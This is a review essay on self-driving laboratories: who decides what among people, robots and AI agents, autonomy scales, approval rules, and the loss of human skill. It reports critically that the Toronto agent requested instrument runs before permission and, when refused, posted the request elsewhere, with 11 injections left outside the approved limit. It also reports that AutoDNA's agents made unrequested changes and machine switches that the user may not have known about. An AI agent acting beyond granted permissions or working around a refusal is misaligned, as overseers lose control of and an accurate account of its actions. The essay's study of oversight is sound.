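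GPT-5's explanations are less certain than its measured results. In round 5, for example, mixtures with an ingredient called spermidine had a median yield of 0.253 grams per litre, compared with 0.131 for those without it. But GPT-5 had chosen the mixtures, so the ones with spermidine may also have contained more of other helpful ingredients. Smith and colleagues say its explanations are plausible but need further testing.

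### AutoDNA's agents write the robots' programs

AutoDNA automated the translation that Ginkgo had left to people. *An AI-native experimental laboratory for autonomous biomolecular engineering* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes six language-model agents. Four plan experiments, search the literature, suggest why a result was poor and keep track of chemicals. A fifth reads the instruments' technical documents and writes control programs. The sixth schedules the programs, runs them and checks the results.

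In one test, a user asked for a procedure that detects particular DNA sequences by making them glow. The programming agent left out a reagent transfer, which would have made the machines heat and measure empty wells, but it found the omission when it checked its code against the descriptions of the instruments. It also added an unrequested step to close the tubes. The automated run and a manual one agreed on which samples were positive, though the agents applied a threshold the user had set, a reading above 3,000.

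A second test gave the agents more freedom. They had to improve a method that builds DNA one letter at a time, with yield as the first priority and speed as the second. They changed the washing liquid, added a detergent and raised the concentrations of several ingredients. The average yield per letter rose from 93.0% to 98.0%. The agents then tried a shorter reaction, but the yield dropped to 97.8% and they stopped.

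They followed the user's priorities, but a chemist in a hurry might have accepted this loss, which may not have been real. When the team later tested the optimised method on a particular sequence, the yield was 97.7%, so differences of a few tenths of a point may be chance.

Small losses add up over a long strand. If each letter has probability $p$ of being added correctly, the share of complete strands with $n$ letters is $p^n$. When $p$ is 97.7%, about 83% of eight-letter strands are complete, but only about 10% of hundred-letter strands would be.

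Wu and colleagues call this result comparable to one that experts published in 2022, but they did not have experts and agents work on the same problem with the same equipment and time. The agents could also search the literature, so they may have started from what experts had already learned. Matching a published yield is good evidence of competence, but it doesn't show that the agents would replace an experienced chemist on a problem with no published answer.

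The agents had some authority over the limits of the search. Tobias and Wahab knew of no fully automated laboratory in 2025 where the computer set those limits. AutoDNA is a partial exception, because its agents chose to try a detergent without picking it from a person's list of variables. They were still restricted to chemicals the laboratory had in stock. GPT-5 could suggest ingredients that were not in stock, but Ginkgo's staff had to find and buy them, and they left out most of the enzymes it proposed because no one sold them.

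### Writing a sentence in DNA and reading it back

For their most complex demonstration, Wu and colleagues asked AutoDNA to store a 46-byte quotation from Stephen Hawking in DNA and then retrieve it. The planning agent split the text across 78 strands of eight letters each. In each strand, four letters recorded its position, three held data and one helped correct errors. The robots built the strands and later prepared and sequenced them so that the agent could decode the text.

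In the 2025 preprint, the cycle took 162.9 hours, 25 instruments and 9,365 machine steps. People intervened only to replenish reagents.

Takahashi, Nguyen and colleagues (2019), in *Demonstration of End-to-End Automation of DNA Data Storage*, had already automated this kind of cycle with a device that wrote, stored and read five bytes. AutoDNA handled more data. Its agents worked out the tasks from a request in ordinary language and reused the method from the 2019 test to build the strands.

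AutoDNA can also serve several users at once. In one trial, the programming agent planned to use a heater for one user's samples, but another user's experiment was already using it. The scheduling agent paused the job, and the programming agent rewrote it for a thermal cycler, which can also hold samples at a set temperature. Sharing the instruments cut the total time for three users' experiments from 473 minutes to 304.

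In a biofoundry, a facility manager might decide whose samples wait, and an engineer might decide whether a different machine can be used. AutoDNA's agents made both decisions. Switching machines was probably harmless here, but two machines set to the same temperature can heat samples differently, as the biofoundry founder with the 42 °C heater suspected. Wu and colleagues do not report whether the switch affected the samples or whether the user learned of it.

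The agents handled faults in code and scheduling better than physical faults. In the synthesis test, about 2.35% of the letters were missing from the DNA. The researchers, not the agents, suspected that magnetic beads were clumping, and they left the problem for future work. *Towards Human-Led, Agent-Driven Autonomous Laboratories for the Life Sciences* (2026) lists "silent failures", contamination and sample mix-ups among the persistent difficulties of biological experiments. An agent that checks only whether each command ran would miss many of these.

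### Who made the seven decisions

| Decision | Robin | GPT-5 at Ginkgo | AutoDNA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the question | People chose the disease, software the approach | People at both companies | People, through their requests |
| Setting the limits | People chose the beads and doses | People, with suggestions from GPT-5 | Agents, within the chemicals in stock |
| Choosing the next experiment | Software ranked the drugs, people tested some of them | GPT-5, subject to software checks | Agents |
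| Translating it into machine steps | People worked out the bench procedure | Ginkgo's staff | Agents |
| Intervening in a run | Not reported | Staff monitored runs; who could stop one is not reported | Agents handled scheduling conflicts; physical faults are not reported |
| Judging the result | Finch, with a human analyst repeating the work | GPT-5 interpreted yields, staff retested the best mixtures | Agents, using people's goals |
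| Answering for the claim | Named authors | Named authors with listed roles | Named authors without listed roles |

The largest gap in all three accounts is what people did when a run went wrong. Ghareeb and colleagues do not report how many bench experiments failed or who decided to repeat them. Smith and colleagues name the staff who monitored Ginkgo's robots but do not describe what they did during a fault. Wu and colleagues do not report how many attempts came before AutoDNA's successful cycle.

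Faults interrupted about 3.9% of the A-Lab's operations. At that rate, AutoDNA's cycle would have had about 365 interruptions, though this comparison is rough because the two laboratories may count steps differently. A run that needed no intervention would be a remarkable engineering achievement, but readers would need a log of faults and abandoned attempts to judge how reliably AutoDNA could repeat it.

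Ghareeb and colleagues also do not explain how they picked the ten drugs for Robin's second round. If they took the top ten on Robin's list, the software had more authority than if they skipped drugs that were expensive or looked unpromising.

### The companies' interest in autonomy

Ginkgo Bioworks' *What is an autonomous lab?* distinguishes automation, which repeats a fixed protocol, from an autonomous laboratory, which can adapt, so that a scientist describes what she wants to learn instead of programming each movement. Ginkgo ranks laboratories from level 0, where people do everything by hand, to level 5, where an agent can plan and order almost any experiment in a field but people still set the research direction.

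The GPT-5 project does not match any single level on this scale. People gave the model a goal and it planned the experiments, which resembles level 4. But Ginkgo's staff wrote the robot programs, which is a feature of levels 1 and 2. Calling the whole project autonomous emphasizes GPT-5's planning over the staff's programming.

Ginkgo has a commercial reason to do this. Its page ends with a form under the heading "Build your own autonomous lab", and the company sells the improved mixture, according to a press release on ManufacturingTomorrow. Kelly argues that automation will shift research spending from mostly people, space and equipment to mostly ingredients. Customers who expect to need few staff will find that argument more convincing. OpenAI also benefits if people believe its models can do laboratory science. The two companies funded the study, and all its authors are current or former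 employees. The work had not been peer reviewed as of the press release in February 2026.

Outside coverage has repeated the companies' emphasis. *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab*, an article in The Decoder, says in its headline that GPT-5 "calls the shots" there, but warns of significant limitations.

FutureHouse made similar claims. In *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin*, Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues (2026) use "end-to-end" for a process in which people did all the bench work. They call Robin's approach "semi-autonomous" in the preprint's abstract, but later describe Robin as the first AI system to "autonomously discover and validate" a treatment candidate. Academic researchers also have reputations to gain. Wu and colleagues describe AutoDNA as needing no human intervention, although people had to replenish its reagents.

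These interests are a reason to be careful with the word "autonomous", but not a reason to dismiss the measurements. Smith and colleagues disclosed the two failed plates and released their checking software for others to inspect. OpenAI also acknowledged that people had to oversee reagent handling and improve the protocols, which is especially credible because it weakens the company's claim.

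## Autonomy scales and access rules: dividing authority in writing

Ginkgo's levels are one example of an autonomy scale, which ranks systems by how much they do without people. Researchers have proposed several others, partly because people use the word "autonomous" loosely. Since a scale only describes a system, a laboratory also needs access rules, which specify in advance what software may do on an instrument and who has to approve it.

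### Levels borrowed from cars

Several of these scales adapt the levels that SAE International, an engineering standards body, wrote for driving automation. *Levels of autonomy in synthetic biology engineering* (2020) compares the investigator to a driver and the laboratory's equipment to the car.

Tobias and Wahab describe an autonomy scale with five levels. At Level 1, machines help with defined tasks, as a liquid handler does. Level 2 adds at least one intellectual task, such as drafting a protocol. A Level 3 system can run the whole cycle from design to interpretation and needs people only when something unusual happens. This is the lowest level that counts as a self-driving laboratory. At Level 4, the system can also revise the hypotheses that a scientist gave it. At Level 5, people set broad goals, keep the machine supplied and receive the results. Tobias and Wahab wrote in 2025 that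 no laboratory had reached Level 5, although Tobias later told Pharmaceutical Technology that some developers may be approaching it.

These scales measure how much people have handed to machines, but not how people divide the rest. The comparison with cars obscures this gap because a car has one driver, so it is obvious who takes over when the automation can't continue. In a biofoundry, it could be the biologist, the engineer or the facility manager, and the laboratory would have the same level in each case.

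### Two laboratories at Level 2

Tobias and Wahab also describe a scale that rates hardware and software separately. The hardware rating runs from 0, where people do the experiments by hand, to 3, where they only restock, reset and maintain the laboratory. The software rating is 0 if people have all the ideas. It is 1 if a computer selects the experiments for a single cycle, 2 if it does so over many cycles, and 3 if it also sets the search space. A table converts the two ratings into an overall level. For ratings between 0 and 2, the conversion amounts to adding them:

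$$\text{overall level} = \text{hardware rating} + \text{software rating}$$

Suppose that robots in one laboratory carry out a whole workflow, but people choose every experiment. Its overall level is 2 + 0 = 2. In another laboratory, an algorithm chooses experiments over many cycles and people do all of them by hand, so its level is 0 + 2 = 2. The overall level therefore does not show whether bench scientists or a machine decide what to test, or who carries out the work.

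The separate ratings are much more informative, but they don't identify who may stop a run, who judges the result or who answers for the claim. Adding more ratings helps only if they concern authority. *The ADePT framework for assessing autonomous laboratory robotics* (Salazar-Villacis and Benyahia, 2026) uses four ratings: adaptability and learning, dexterity, perception, and task complexity. These would help a laboratory choose a robot, but a very dexterous robot may still need a technician's permission before every movement.

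### Shared X-ray and neutron instruments

Facilities that produce intense beams of X-rays or neutrons lend their instruments to visiting scientists, often for only 48 to 96 hours. *Benchmarking Autonomy in Scientific Experiments* (Le Houx, 2026) proposes an autonomy scale, BASE, for these facilities. Visitors cannot spend most of their time training software on the instrument, so Le Houx wants the software trained beforehand on a digital twin, a detailed simulation of the instrument.

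| BASE level | What the system does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 0, manual | Nothing without an operator | Align the instrument, measure and manage the data |
| 1, scripted | Follows fixed commands, even if the sample has degraded | Write the commands |
| 2, reflexive | Adjusts focus or alignment from simple readings | Decide what to measure |
| 3, heuristic | Looks for particular features within fixed limits | Define the features, and take over outside the limits |
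| 4, supervisory | Plans a strategy across many samples | Can veto major changes |
| 5, autonomous | Forms hypotheses, tests them and updates its model | Do not intervene |

Speed alone does not raise a robot's level on this scale. A robot that changes samples very quickly is still at Level 1 if it follows a fixed script.

Level 3 is difficult to reach because raw data from these instruments often mean little until a computer has turned them into a picture of the sample. The software has to do this in time to act on what it finds. Le Houx expresses the requirement as

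$$\tau_{\text{loop}} \le \frac{t_{\text{dynamics}}}{\kappa}$$

where $\tau_{\text{loop}}$ is the time from reading the detector to moving the instrument, $t_{\text{dynamics}}$ is how quickly the sample changes, and $\kappa$ is a safety factor of at least 10. For example, a crack that grows by one micrometre a second takes 100 milliseconds to advance by 100 nanometres. If that is the smallest detail the scientist wants to see, the software has 10 milliseconds to respond. Sending a 100-megabyte image over a fast network link takes about 80.

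If the software is too slow, or the data look too unfamiliar, control returns to a person. This makes sense for an unfamiliar sample that is changing slowly. It is little help with the crack. A person needs about 200 milliseconds just to react to something on a screen, so she would have authority over a decision she could not make in time.

Le Houx rejects Level 5 for shared facilities because failures there are expensive and users' experiments vary widely. Software that drove a motor too far could destroy unique equipment and close the instrument to everyone else. Software that looks for surprising data can also mistake a faulty detector's data for a discovery. Under the proposal, an anomaly would count as a possible discovery only if the beam, detector and motors were all working normally. Experiments that explore unknown kinds of failure would stay at Level 3, with a person checking the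 findings.

Under the proposal, visiting scientists define what to look for, decide how to trade time against radiation dose, and interpret the findings. They may bring their own control software but must first submit it for testing on the simulated instrument. Software that passes may move the real instrument and decide where and when to measure. Facility staff maintain the simulation and the interlocks, which are physical limits that block dangerous movements whatever the command.

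One effect is that safety checks depend less on the beamline scientist, the staff member who looks after an instrument and helps its visitors. Much of that person's authority would pass to whoever maintains the simulation.

### Who is liable for a collision

Le Houx also proposes a formula to decide who is liable if software damages the hardware. It uses the probability $P$ that the simulation had given to what actually happened:

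$$\Delta = -\ln P$$

If $\Delta$ is above an agreed threshold, the simulation failed to warn of the accident and the facility is liable. Otherwise the user is liable for ignoring the warning.

Suppose the threshold is 5, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.7%, and a visitor's software drives a motor into a sample holder. If the simulated probability of this collision was 20%, $\Delta$ is 1.6, which is below the threshold, and the visitor is liable. If the simulated probability was one in a million, $\Delta$ is 13.8, which is above it, and the facility is liable.

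Using the formula is clearer than arguing about liability after an accident, but it favours the facility, which runs the simulation, calibrates the threshold and keeps the log. A vague simulation that gave each of many possible accidents a 1% chance would make users liable for all of them, since $\Delta$ would be 4.6. The paper also makes the facility liable whenever its interlocks fail to block an unsafe command. If the simulation predicted a collision and the interlocks did not prevent it, the user would be liable under the formula and the facility would be liable under this second rule.

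Neither rule covers a wasted visit. If the software spends three days measuring the wrong part of a sample, nothing breaks, but the visitors go home without their data. BASE is a theoretical proposal, and Le Houx does not report any facility using these rules, so nobody knows yet how disputes over wasted visits would be settled.

### The A-Lab at Level 4 and Level 5

Tobias and Wahab place the A-Lab at Level 4. Le Houx cites it as a demonstration of Level 5, in which the scientific loop "operates entirely independent of human supervision". But the A-Lab's builders reported that people screened its targets beforehand and retried some failed syntheses afterwards. The Level 5 description roughly fits the work between those steps, when software chose recipes and judged the products.

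Even at that stage, the A-Lab did not meet BASE's definition of Level 5, which requires the system to form the hypotheses. Later in the paper, Le Houx calls Level 5 discovery "a theoretical horizon", which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a laboratory has already demonstrated it.

Raters also disagree about the mobile robot chemist. Tobias and Wahab put the Liverpool robot at Level 3, while *Cross-disciplinary perspectives on the potential for artificial intelligence across chemistry* gives a "mobile robotic chemist" as an example of level 4. Level 4 on that paper's scale includes automating the set-up, but the Liverpool team had set up the robot's workflow themselves.

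These disagreements probably arise because raters begin at different points. A rater who starts when the robots begin to move will see the A-Lab as almost independent, while one who starts with the choice of targets will see people making important decisions. A single number can be useful for sorting many systems roughly. To describe who decided what, it is better to name who made each of the seven decisions, so that readers can check each part separately.

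### A campaign approved in advance

Tobias and Wahab want people to approve every plan and piece of code, and they want laboratories to prevent any changes after approval. This is hard to combine with a closed loop, because most later plans do not exist when the loop starts. People could instead approve the limits of a whole campaign and let software choose within them.

Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues (November 2026) tried this at the University of Toronto in *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*. The task was to find which oxidant, and how much of it, best converts p-toluidine into a dye. A language-model agent proposed six oxidant systems in four amounts each, using what the laboratory had in stock. Chemists reviewed the design and prepared the plate by hand, adding four control wells for a total of 28. An instrument then separated the substances in each sample by liquid chromatography and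 analysed them by mass spectrometry, with one injection per measurement.

| Party | Could decide | Could not decide |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher | The objective, permitted wells, method, injection volume and maximum number of injections; whether the agent could run, and when to stop it | How to amend an approved campaign through the interface, which had no such function |
| Agent | Which permitted well to measure next, which to repeat, how to interpret the data, and when it had answered the question | Whether to approve the campaign, change the method or exceed the limit |
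| Laboratory software | Whether a request met the approved limits and the instrument was free | Whether an experiment was chemically hazardous |

The agent requested an injection before the researcher had switched on its permission to run. The software refused, so the agent posted the request in a shared project room. In total, the software refused or deferred 12 requests, some because the queue was full or wells were already waiting. At one point the researcher sent no messages for almost eight and a half hours, during which the agent submitted 13 wells and analysed 16 results.

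About 20 minutes after approving the campaign, the researcher asked for every well to be measured and raised the limit from 20 injections to 30. Because the interface could not amend an approved campaign, this change went into the campaign record without passing through the approval step. The agent could still choose the order and the repeats, but it could no longer skip a well.

The campaign used 20 injections, so it would have stayed within the original limit. But this total leaves out 11 single injections that the agent submitted before the campaign was approved. Anyone who read only the approved limit would have underestimated how much the agent used the instrument.

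Potassium permanganate was easily the best oxidant. At the largest amount tested, it produced about 30% of the theoretical maximum of dye. The best wells of the next three systems produced only about 7% to 8% as much as that well, and were too close to rank. A separate analysis in the instrument maker's software also ranked permanganate first, and three chemists agreed with the agent's identification of the dye. Two wells gave no usable data, and the team tested each condition only once.

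Since the researcher had every well measured, the campaign did not show whether the agent could choose wells efficiently. Liu and colleagues therefore ran 23 simulated campaigns, in which the agent received the stored result for a well only after selecting it. When allowed eight or more injections, the agent always identified the best well, typically measuring it at about the seventh. If the wells were measured in random order, the best of 28 would come up at injection 14.5 on average.

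Random order is a weak comparison, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. All four permanganate wells produced far more dye than any other well. A chemist could therefore have found the best well within nine injections by testing one amount of each oxidant system, then the other three amounts of the system that produced the most dye. So the study is better evidence that an agent can work within approved limits than that it chooses measurements unusually well.

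The limit also seemed to affect how the agent searched. In the one simulated campaign that allowed 28 injections, enough for the whole plate, the agent worked through the wells in sequence and reached the best one only at the 21st. A single run is weak evidence, but if the pattern holds, a researcher who sets a generous limit may also be influencing choices she thinks she has left to the agent.

### A human check at every stage

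A 2026 proposal in the journal *SLAS Technology* would have people intervene much more often. According to R&D World, the proposal describes a synthetic biology laboratory with four AI agents. One designs an organism, another directs robots to build and measure it, a third interprets the data, and a fourth coordinates the other three. The proposal rejects fully blind automation as ethically unacceptable and calls for a human check at every transition in the design-build-test-learn cycle. People would also keep final authority over hypotheses, oversee biosafety and be able to audit the software's reasoning.

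Under the proposal, a laboratory rates its method, analysis and hypotheses separately as assisted, partially automated or completely automated, rather than giving itself one overall level. It might fully automate its data analysis but use software only to assist with hypotheses. Separate ratings are closer to the way real laboratories divide the seven decisions. But partial automation here means that people are involved between steps, and compulsory checks would involve them between stages even in a "completely" automated laboratory.

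The checks would also take time. R&D World notes that one project can need hundreds of cycles. A project with 200 cycles and four transitions in each would need 800 checks, which would take 200 hours at 15 minutes each. Robots that finished a stage overnight would have to wait for a person to arrive. A person who has approved several hundred similar requests may also stop reading them carefully. It would probably be safer to require careful approval before robots build a new organism, and let routine measurements continue within limits, as the Toronto laboratory did.

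### Dividing science into tasks

To write down who decides what, someone must first divide research into parts. In *Remaking the landscape of scientific expertise*, Peterson, Koch and Panofsky (2026) study projects that do this to automate the parts. They interviewed 26 people, including contractors and programme managers, about projects funded by the US defence research agency DARPA and others. Only a conference abstract appears to be available, and it names no individual projects.

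The three sociologists found that the projects break scientific work into separate tasks rather than trying to build a complete robot scientist. These tasks include having insights, doing experiments with trained hands, and judging claims. Individual projects often keep some role for scientists, but Peterson and colleagues argue that together the projects amount to a plan for automating all of science.

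For example, one project might automate forming hypotheses and leave people to judge the results, while another does the reverse. Both teams could truthfully report that scientists still make an important decision. But if a laboratory adopted both systems, people might make neither decision, and a scale that rated each project separately would not reveal this.

The Toronto study, partly funded by DARPA, shows how this could happen gradually. It automated one step, from analysing results to choosing the next measurement, while a researcher approved the limits. Liu and colleagues propose that the agent next also choose which reaction conditions to prepare. Each extension may be reasonable, but after several of them somebody would have to keep track of which decisions people still make.

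Peterson and colleagues also argue that such projects change research to suit machines, for example by standardising vocabularies and data formats. Le Houx recommends such changes, including instruments that broadcast their motor ranges and safety limits so that visiting software can use them immediately. This would save visitors time. However, a beamline scientist may know that a particular motor sticks on cold mornings, and the software will not account for that unless somebody enters it in the right format.

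### Written limits and unwritten work

The Toronto study is good evidence for written rules. The rules kept the agent off the instrument until a person gave permission, and Liu and colleagues could report from the records that a limit had changed outside the approval step. In a laboratory with only informal understandings, probably nobody would have noticed the change. With written rules, the bench scientist in the yeast laboratory would also know who may change the 0.1 cutoff.

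The main objection is that rules cover only the work their writers thought of. The Toronto rules controlled every injection in the campaign, but the problem with the two unusable wells probably arose earlier, when people transferred the samples. The approved limits did not cover the hand filtering of each well through a pipette tip packed with a drying agent, which diluted the samples by varying amounts.

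When the researcher later asked for the two wells to be measured again, the software refused one request because somebody was running the instrument directly from the manufacturer's program. A person at the instrument had priority over the agent's queue, regardless of what the campaign's limits allowed. Someone still has to coordinate with that person, which is articulation work, even when permissions are written down.

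People will change their plans, which is a reason to write rules that they can change openly. If the interface has no way to amend a campaign, a researcher in a hurry will bypass it. The rules should also name particular people rather than "a human". If a gripper jams at two in the morning, for example, the technician on duty might be allowed to free it, but only the biologist who owns the samples could abandon the plate. If she did not answer within half an hour, the technician would put the plate in the fridge. The technician would still sometimes have to improvise, because the rule would not cover cases such as a full fridge.

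## Skill, repair work, credit and blame

A technician who is authorized to free a jammed gripper at night may not know how. She learns by doing it, and the better the robot works, the less practice she gets. Lisanne Bainbridge explained how this happens in a 1983 argument about industrial plants that also draws on examples from aircraft.

### Why automation can leave people the hardest work

Bainbridge (1983) argues in *Ironies of Automation* that plant designers who think operators are unreliable will automate as much as possible and leave them the tasks that the designers can't work out how to automate. The operators end up with an arbitrary collection of tasks, mainly watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

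Taking over from a machine requires manual skill. An experienced operator moves a process to a new setting with a few adjustments, while a novice overshoots in one direction and then the other. This skill fades without use, so an expert who has only watched the machine for years may perform like a novice when taking over. By then, something has already gone wrong and the usual actions may not work.

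The operator then has to find the fault. Bainbridge argues that people easily recall only what they use often, and that they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing what happens, so classroom teaching is a poor substitute. The first people to supervise an automated plant had usually run it by hand, but their successors will not have done so. Operators also need to know the plant's current state, and on manual plants some came in up to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for it.

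Watching the machine is hard too. Experiments have shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An automatic alarm can detect problems instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Managers can make operators write down the readings, but people can copy numbers without taking them in.

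Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get so little practice at work. She suggests a short period of manual control in every shift, or practice on a simulator, though nobody can simulate an unknown fault. She also finds it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them for intelligence. *The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) extends her idea to engineers' reliance on training and procedures as well as on automation.

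### Which skills laboratories might lose

Laboratories can usually stop work when something fails, which gives them an advantage over power stations and aircraft. Bainbridge recommends automatic shutdown wherever it is simple and cheap, and considers people impressive problem solvers when they have enough time. A technician who puts the plate in the fridge, for example, has until morning to think about the fault.

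But laboratory faults can be harder to notice. Bainbridge warns that automatic control can hide a developing failure by compensating for it. A closed loop could do the same. If a worn pipette gradually delivers less of an ingredient, the algorithm may choose recipes with more of it. The yields would stay high, but the published recipe would be wrong.

How much practice people get also depends on the speed of the laboratory. If it processes $r$ samples a day, a fraction $f$ of them have a certain kind of fault, and $n$ people share the work of dealing with these faults, then each person meets one on average every

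$$T = \frac{n}{r f} \text{ days}$$

Suppose one sample in 1,000 has a fault that takes a chemist's judgement to recognise, and five students share the work. If the laboratory runs 20 samples a day, each student meets such a fault about every 250 days, compared with every 25 days at 200 samples a day. A faster laboratory can therefore give people more practice with rare faults, if somebody notices them. This fits an exception that Bainbridge accepts, which is that frequent alarms give operators plenty of experience.

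Most of the A-Lab's recorded faults were mechanical, so the students who look after it get regular practice with robot arms. But freeing a stuck crucible teaches them little about reading an X-ray pattern. They could become better at repairing robots while losing, or never gaining, the skill to judge what the robots have made.

No study seems to have measured researchers' bench skills before and after their laboratory automated. The biofoundry founder had done the step by hand before suspecting a poorly fitting heater, which is consistent with Bainbridge's argument but is only one person's account. There is also some evidence that laboratories lose the newer skills. A synthetic biologist told Douglas that people on short contracts don't necessarily pass on what they know, so a team might own a great robot that nobody can use. That loss comes from staff turnover rather than the lack of practice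 Bainbridge described.

A laboratory could test her argument by planting faults, such as a heater that runs four degrees too cool. It would count against her if students who had only used robots found these faults as quickly as students trained at the bench, or if researchers who had not touched a pipette for a year did as well as those who used one every week. Software might also find the faults better than any of these people. In that case people would still have lost the skill, but the laboratory would need it less, much as biologists can now sequence DNA without knowing how to pour a gel.

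### The small tasks that multiply

Many people expect digital tools to free researchers from routine work, according to the University of Manchester's *How are everyday scientific practices influenced by automation and digitalization?*. Such work persists in synthetic biology, however. Ribeiro, Meckin and colleagues attribute this to what they call amplification, in which automation increases the number of small tasks, and diversification, in which it adds new kinds.

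For example, a biologist who tests ten yeast strains by hand can write their names on the tubes. If a robot tests a thousand, she has many more names to check, which is amplification. She may also have to convert the names into a format the robot's software accepts and work out why it rejected 12 of them. These tasks are diversification because they did not exist at the bench.

In *When AI complicates our work instead of simplifying it* (Ribeiro), the lead researcher adds that many workers might regard the new tasks as mundane. This affects credit, because people seldom mention such tasks when they describe how they got a result. Checking names is useful, since a mislabelled strain can ruin a study, but a student who spends most of her day on it also has less time to learn how yeast behaves.

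### Keeping a humanoid robot upright

*Accomplishing Robotic Autonomy* (Xu and Hauser, 2024) gives a closer view of repair work by engineers. Over about a year in a university robotics laboratory in the United States, Xu and Hauser made 45 visits of two to five hours each, followed two projects involving 16 roboticists, and interviewed seven of them. One project was building a humanoid robot, which they call Dra, and the other a chair-like robot to move hospital patients. This was not a self-driving laboratory, and neither robot carried out scientific experiments, but the engineers faced a similar problem of getting a machine to handle ordinary objects reliably.

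The robot Dra hung from the ceiling in a harness. When the team tested whether it could put a hammer-like object in a box, one engineer held it and another pressed his feet against its heels to keep it steady. They marked the floor and table with bright tape because Dra could reach the object only from one position. Repairs took up a large part of their time. One engineer recalled spending about two hours on a stripped screw without removing it.

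The team later made a video of Dra cooking instant noodles. An operator wearing a virtual-reality headset controlled Dra's movements, and people off camera opened the packet and poured the water, which might have damaged the robot. The title identified the video as a teleoperation demonstration, and captions showed how much the team had sped it up. A careful viewer would know that a person was controlling the robot, but not how much other help it needed.

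Xu and Hauser interpret this work as care, using categories from nursing research such as protecting a patient and accommodating an inability. They adopted this approach during the fieldwork, after noticing how gently the engineers treated the robots. The approach highlights work that an engineering paper would leave out, but it may also have led them to see care in what was ordinary caution with expensive equipment. They did not count the hours spent on each kind of work.

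The first researcher, now writing as Yifan Xu Miller, draws stronger conclusions in Just Tech's *Behind the Curtain*. She reports that repairs often took several days to two weeks, and that the engineers dismissed the work as tinkering. When a four-legged robot lost contact with its control system, two of them laughed and said there were thirty possible causes. She argues that junior staff do much of this work while the institution gets the credit. This could happen without anyone intending it, since people who see a repair as tinkering will probably leave it out of a paper. Observations from one laboratory cannot show how common the pattern is, and self-driving laboratories may differ. The A-Lab's team, for example, published a count of the laboratory's faults.

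### Repairing an experiment from another room

Researchers at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California studied a way to make some repairs without entering the laboratory (Wu, Vecina Tercero and colleagues, 2026, *Toward Resilient Self-Driving Laboratories through Telerobotic Interventions*). A person watches through a camera on a robot arm's wrist and steers the arm with a device like a computer mouse that also moves up and down and rotates.

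The first experiment staged three faults: the robot had stopped partway through moving a vial, somebody had removed a vial holder, or the gripper had dropped a vial on its side. Six men with little experience of remote control made 86 attempts to fix these faults. In half of the attempts, a single knob controlled all six directions of movement and rotation. In the other half, separate buttons controlled two of the rotations, which made it harder to tilt the gripper by accident.

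Success rose from 70.5% with the single knob to 80.4% with the separate buttons, and successful repairs took about 26 seconds less on average. All six men must have been faster with the buttons. The team reports a probability of 0.031 for the difference in time, and with six people this test gives that value only if every one of them changes in the same direction:

$$2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^6 \approx 0.031$$

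In a second experiment, eight people steered the arm around obstacles to line up two markers. Fewer than half of their first two attempts succeeded, mostly because they stretched the arm too far or moved it into a position where it was hard to control. By the sixth attempt, all eight succeeded. They then saw recommended routes and tried to copy them. With a route divided into simple steps, the average time fell from 77 seconds to 39. But Wu and colleagues acknowledge that practice may explain part of the improvement, because everyone did the unguided attempts first.

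These results suggest that one part of Bainbridge's problem may be fairly easy to solve, because people learned the movements within a few tries. The team did not test them again months later, when the skill might have faded. It also did not test whether people could diagnose a hidden fault, such as a heater that runs too cool, which is harder to notice than a vial lying on its side.

The experiments also measured only whether the operator restored the set-up. For the fallen vial, success meant delivering it to its holder without a collision or similar mishap. In a real laboratory, someone would still have to decide whether the liquid inside was fit to use. The operator might be an engineer who can return the vial but doesn't know whether shaking ruins the sample. A laboratory that lets the run restart automatically after a repair may skip the separate decision about whether the sample is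 still usable.

### What scientists would hand over

Bainbridge knew of one automated plant where managers had to stay for the night shift, because otherwise the operators switched it back to manual. She thought this showed how much skill mattered to the operators. Scientists also have preferences about which work to keep doing themselves, and three interview studies give some idea of what those preferences are.

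Douglas conducted his interviews at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, between November 2022 and May 2023. Four of the 16 participants whose answers he analysed were automation engineers. The other 12 worked in computational design, conservation, materials science and synthetic biology. They were mostly glad to let machines do repetitive pipetting, handle hazardous materials and measure volumes too small to measure by hand. A materials scientist also welcomed software that chose the next settings in a long series of similar experiments.

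They were more cautious about interpretation. One automation engineer would not want to automate data analysis, and another worried about bias and accuracy. Douglas presents hesitation about data analysis as a general finding, but it appears to rest on these two people. Their hesitation is notable because they build laboratory robots and have no obvious reason to resist automation. A third engineer thought robots could miss small changes that a person at the bench would notice.

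The conservation researchers had seen people ignore a machine's advice, which is the opposite problem. One said that environmental managers dislike being told that a plan is optimal, and often take only a general impression from it. Another offered them simpler plans that they could understand, though these performed perhaps 10% worse. These interviews took place around the release of ChatGPT, so they don't show what the same people would now think of language-model agents.

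The second study, *Ethics of Autonomous Experimental Systems* (2025), reports interviews with bioengineers and materials scientists in the New York area. The decision to automate depended partly on cost, the scientist's experience, whether people would validate the experiments, and whether colleagues would trust a material made by a machine. This suggests that scientists consider their audience. For example, a chemist who trusts her robot may still repeat its best result by hand because she expects sceptical reviewers. The conference abstract does not give the number of interviews or list the tasks that participants would keep for themselves.

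Guo (2026) interviewed 12 people who do hands-on work in fields such as nuclear fusion, biochemistry and primate research. They gave three reasons for not using AI in physical tasks: the consequences of a mistake could be too serious, the tools were awkward to use in that setting, and the tools lacked people's tacit knowledge. The first two reasons could keep even a competent system out of the laboratory. A fusion researcher might accept that software is right 99% of the time and still refuse to let it adjust equipment that one mistake could destroy.

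### A case for stronger human oversight

The sociologists Renan Leonel da Silva and Gil Eyal and the legal scholar Li Du take a firmer position in *Scientists might be reaffirming the relevance of human oversight* (2026), an opinion article without new data. Applying Bainbridge's argument to AI, they argue that as a system becomes more capable and harder to understand, people become less able to supervise it, even though its mistakes may matter more. They expect young scientists to suffer most. Older colleagues learned how a pipette feels when something is wrong by doing the work by hand, but students who train in self-driving laboratories may never learn this.

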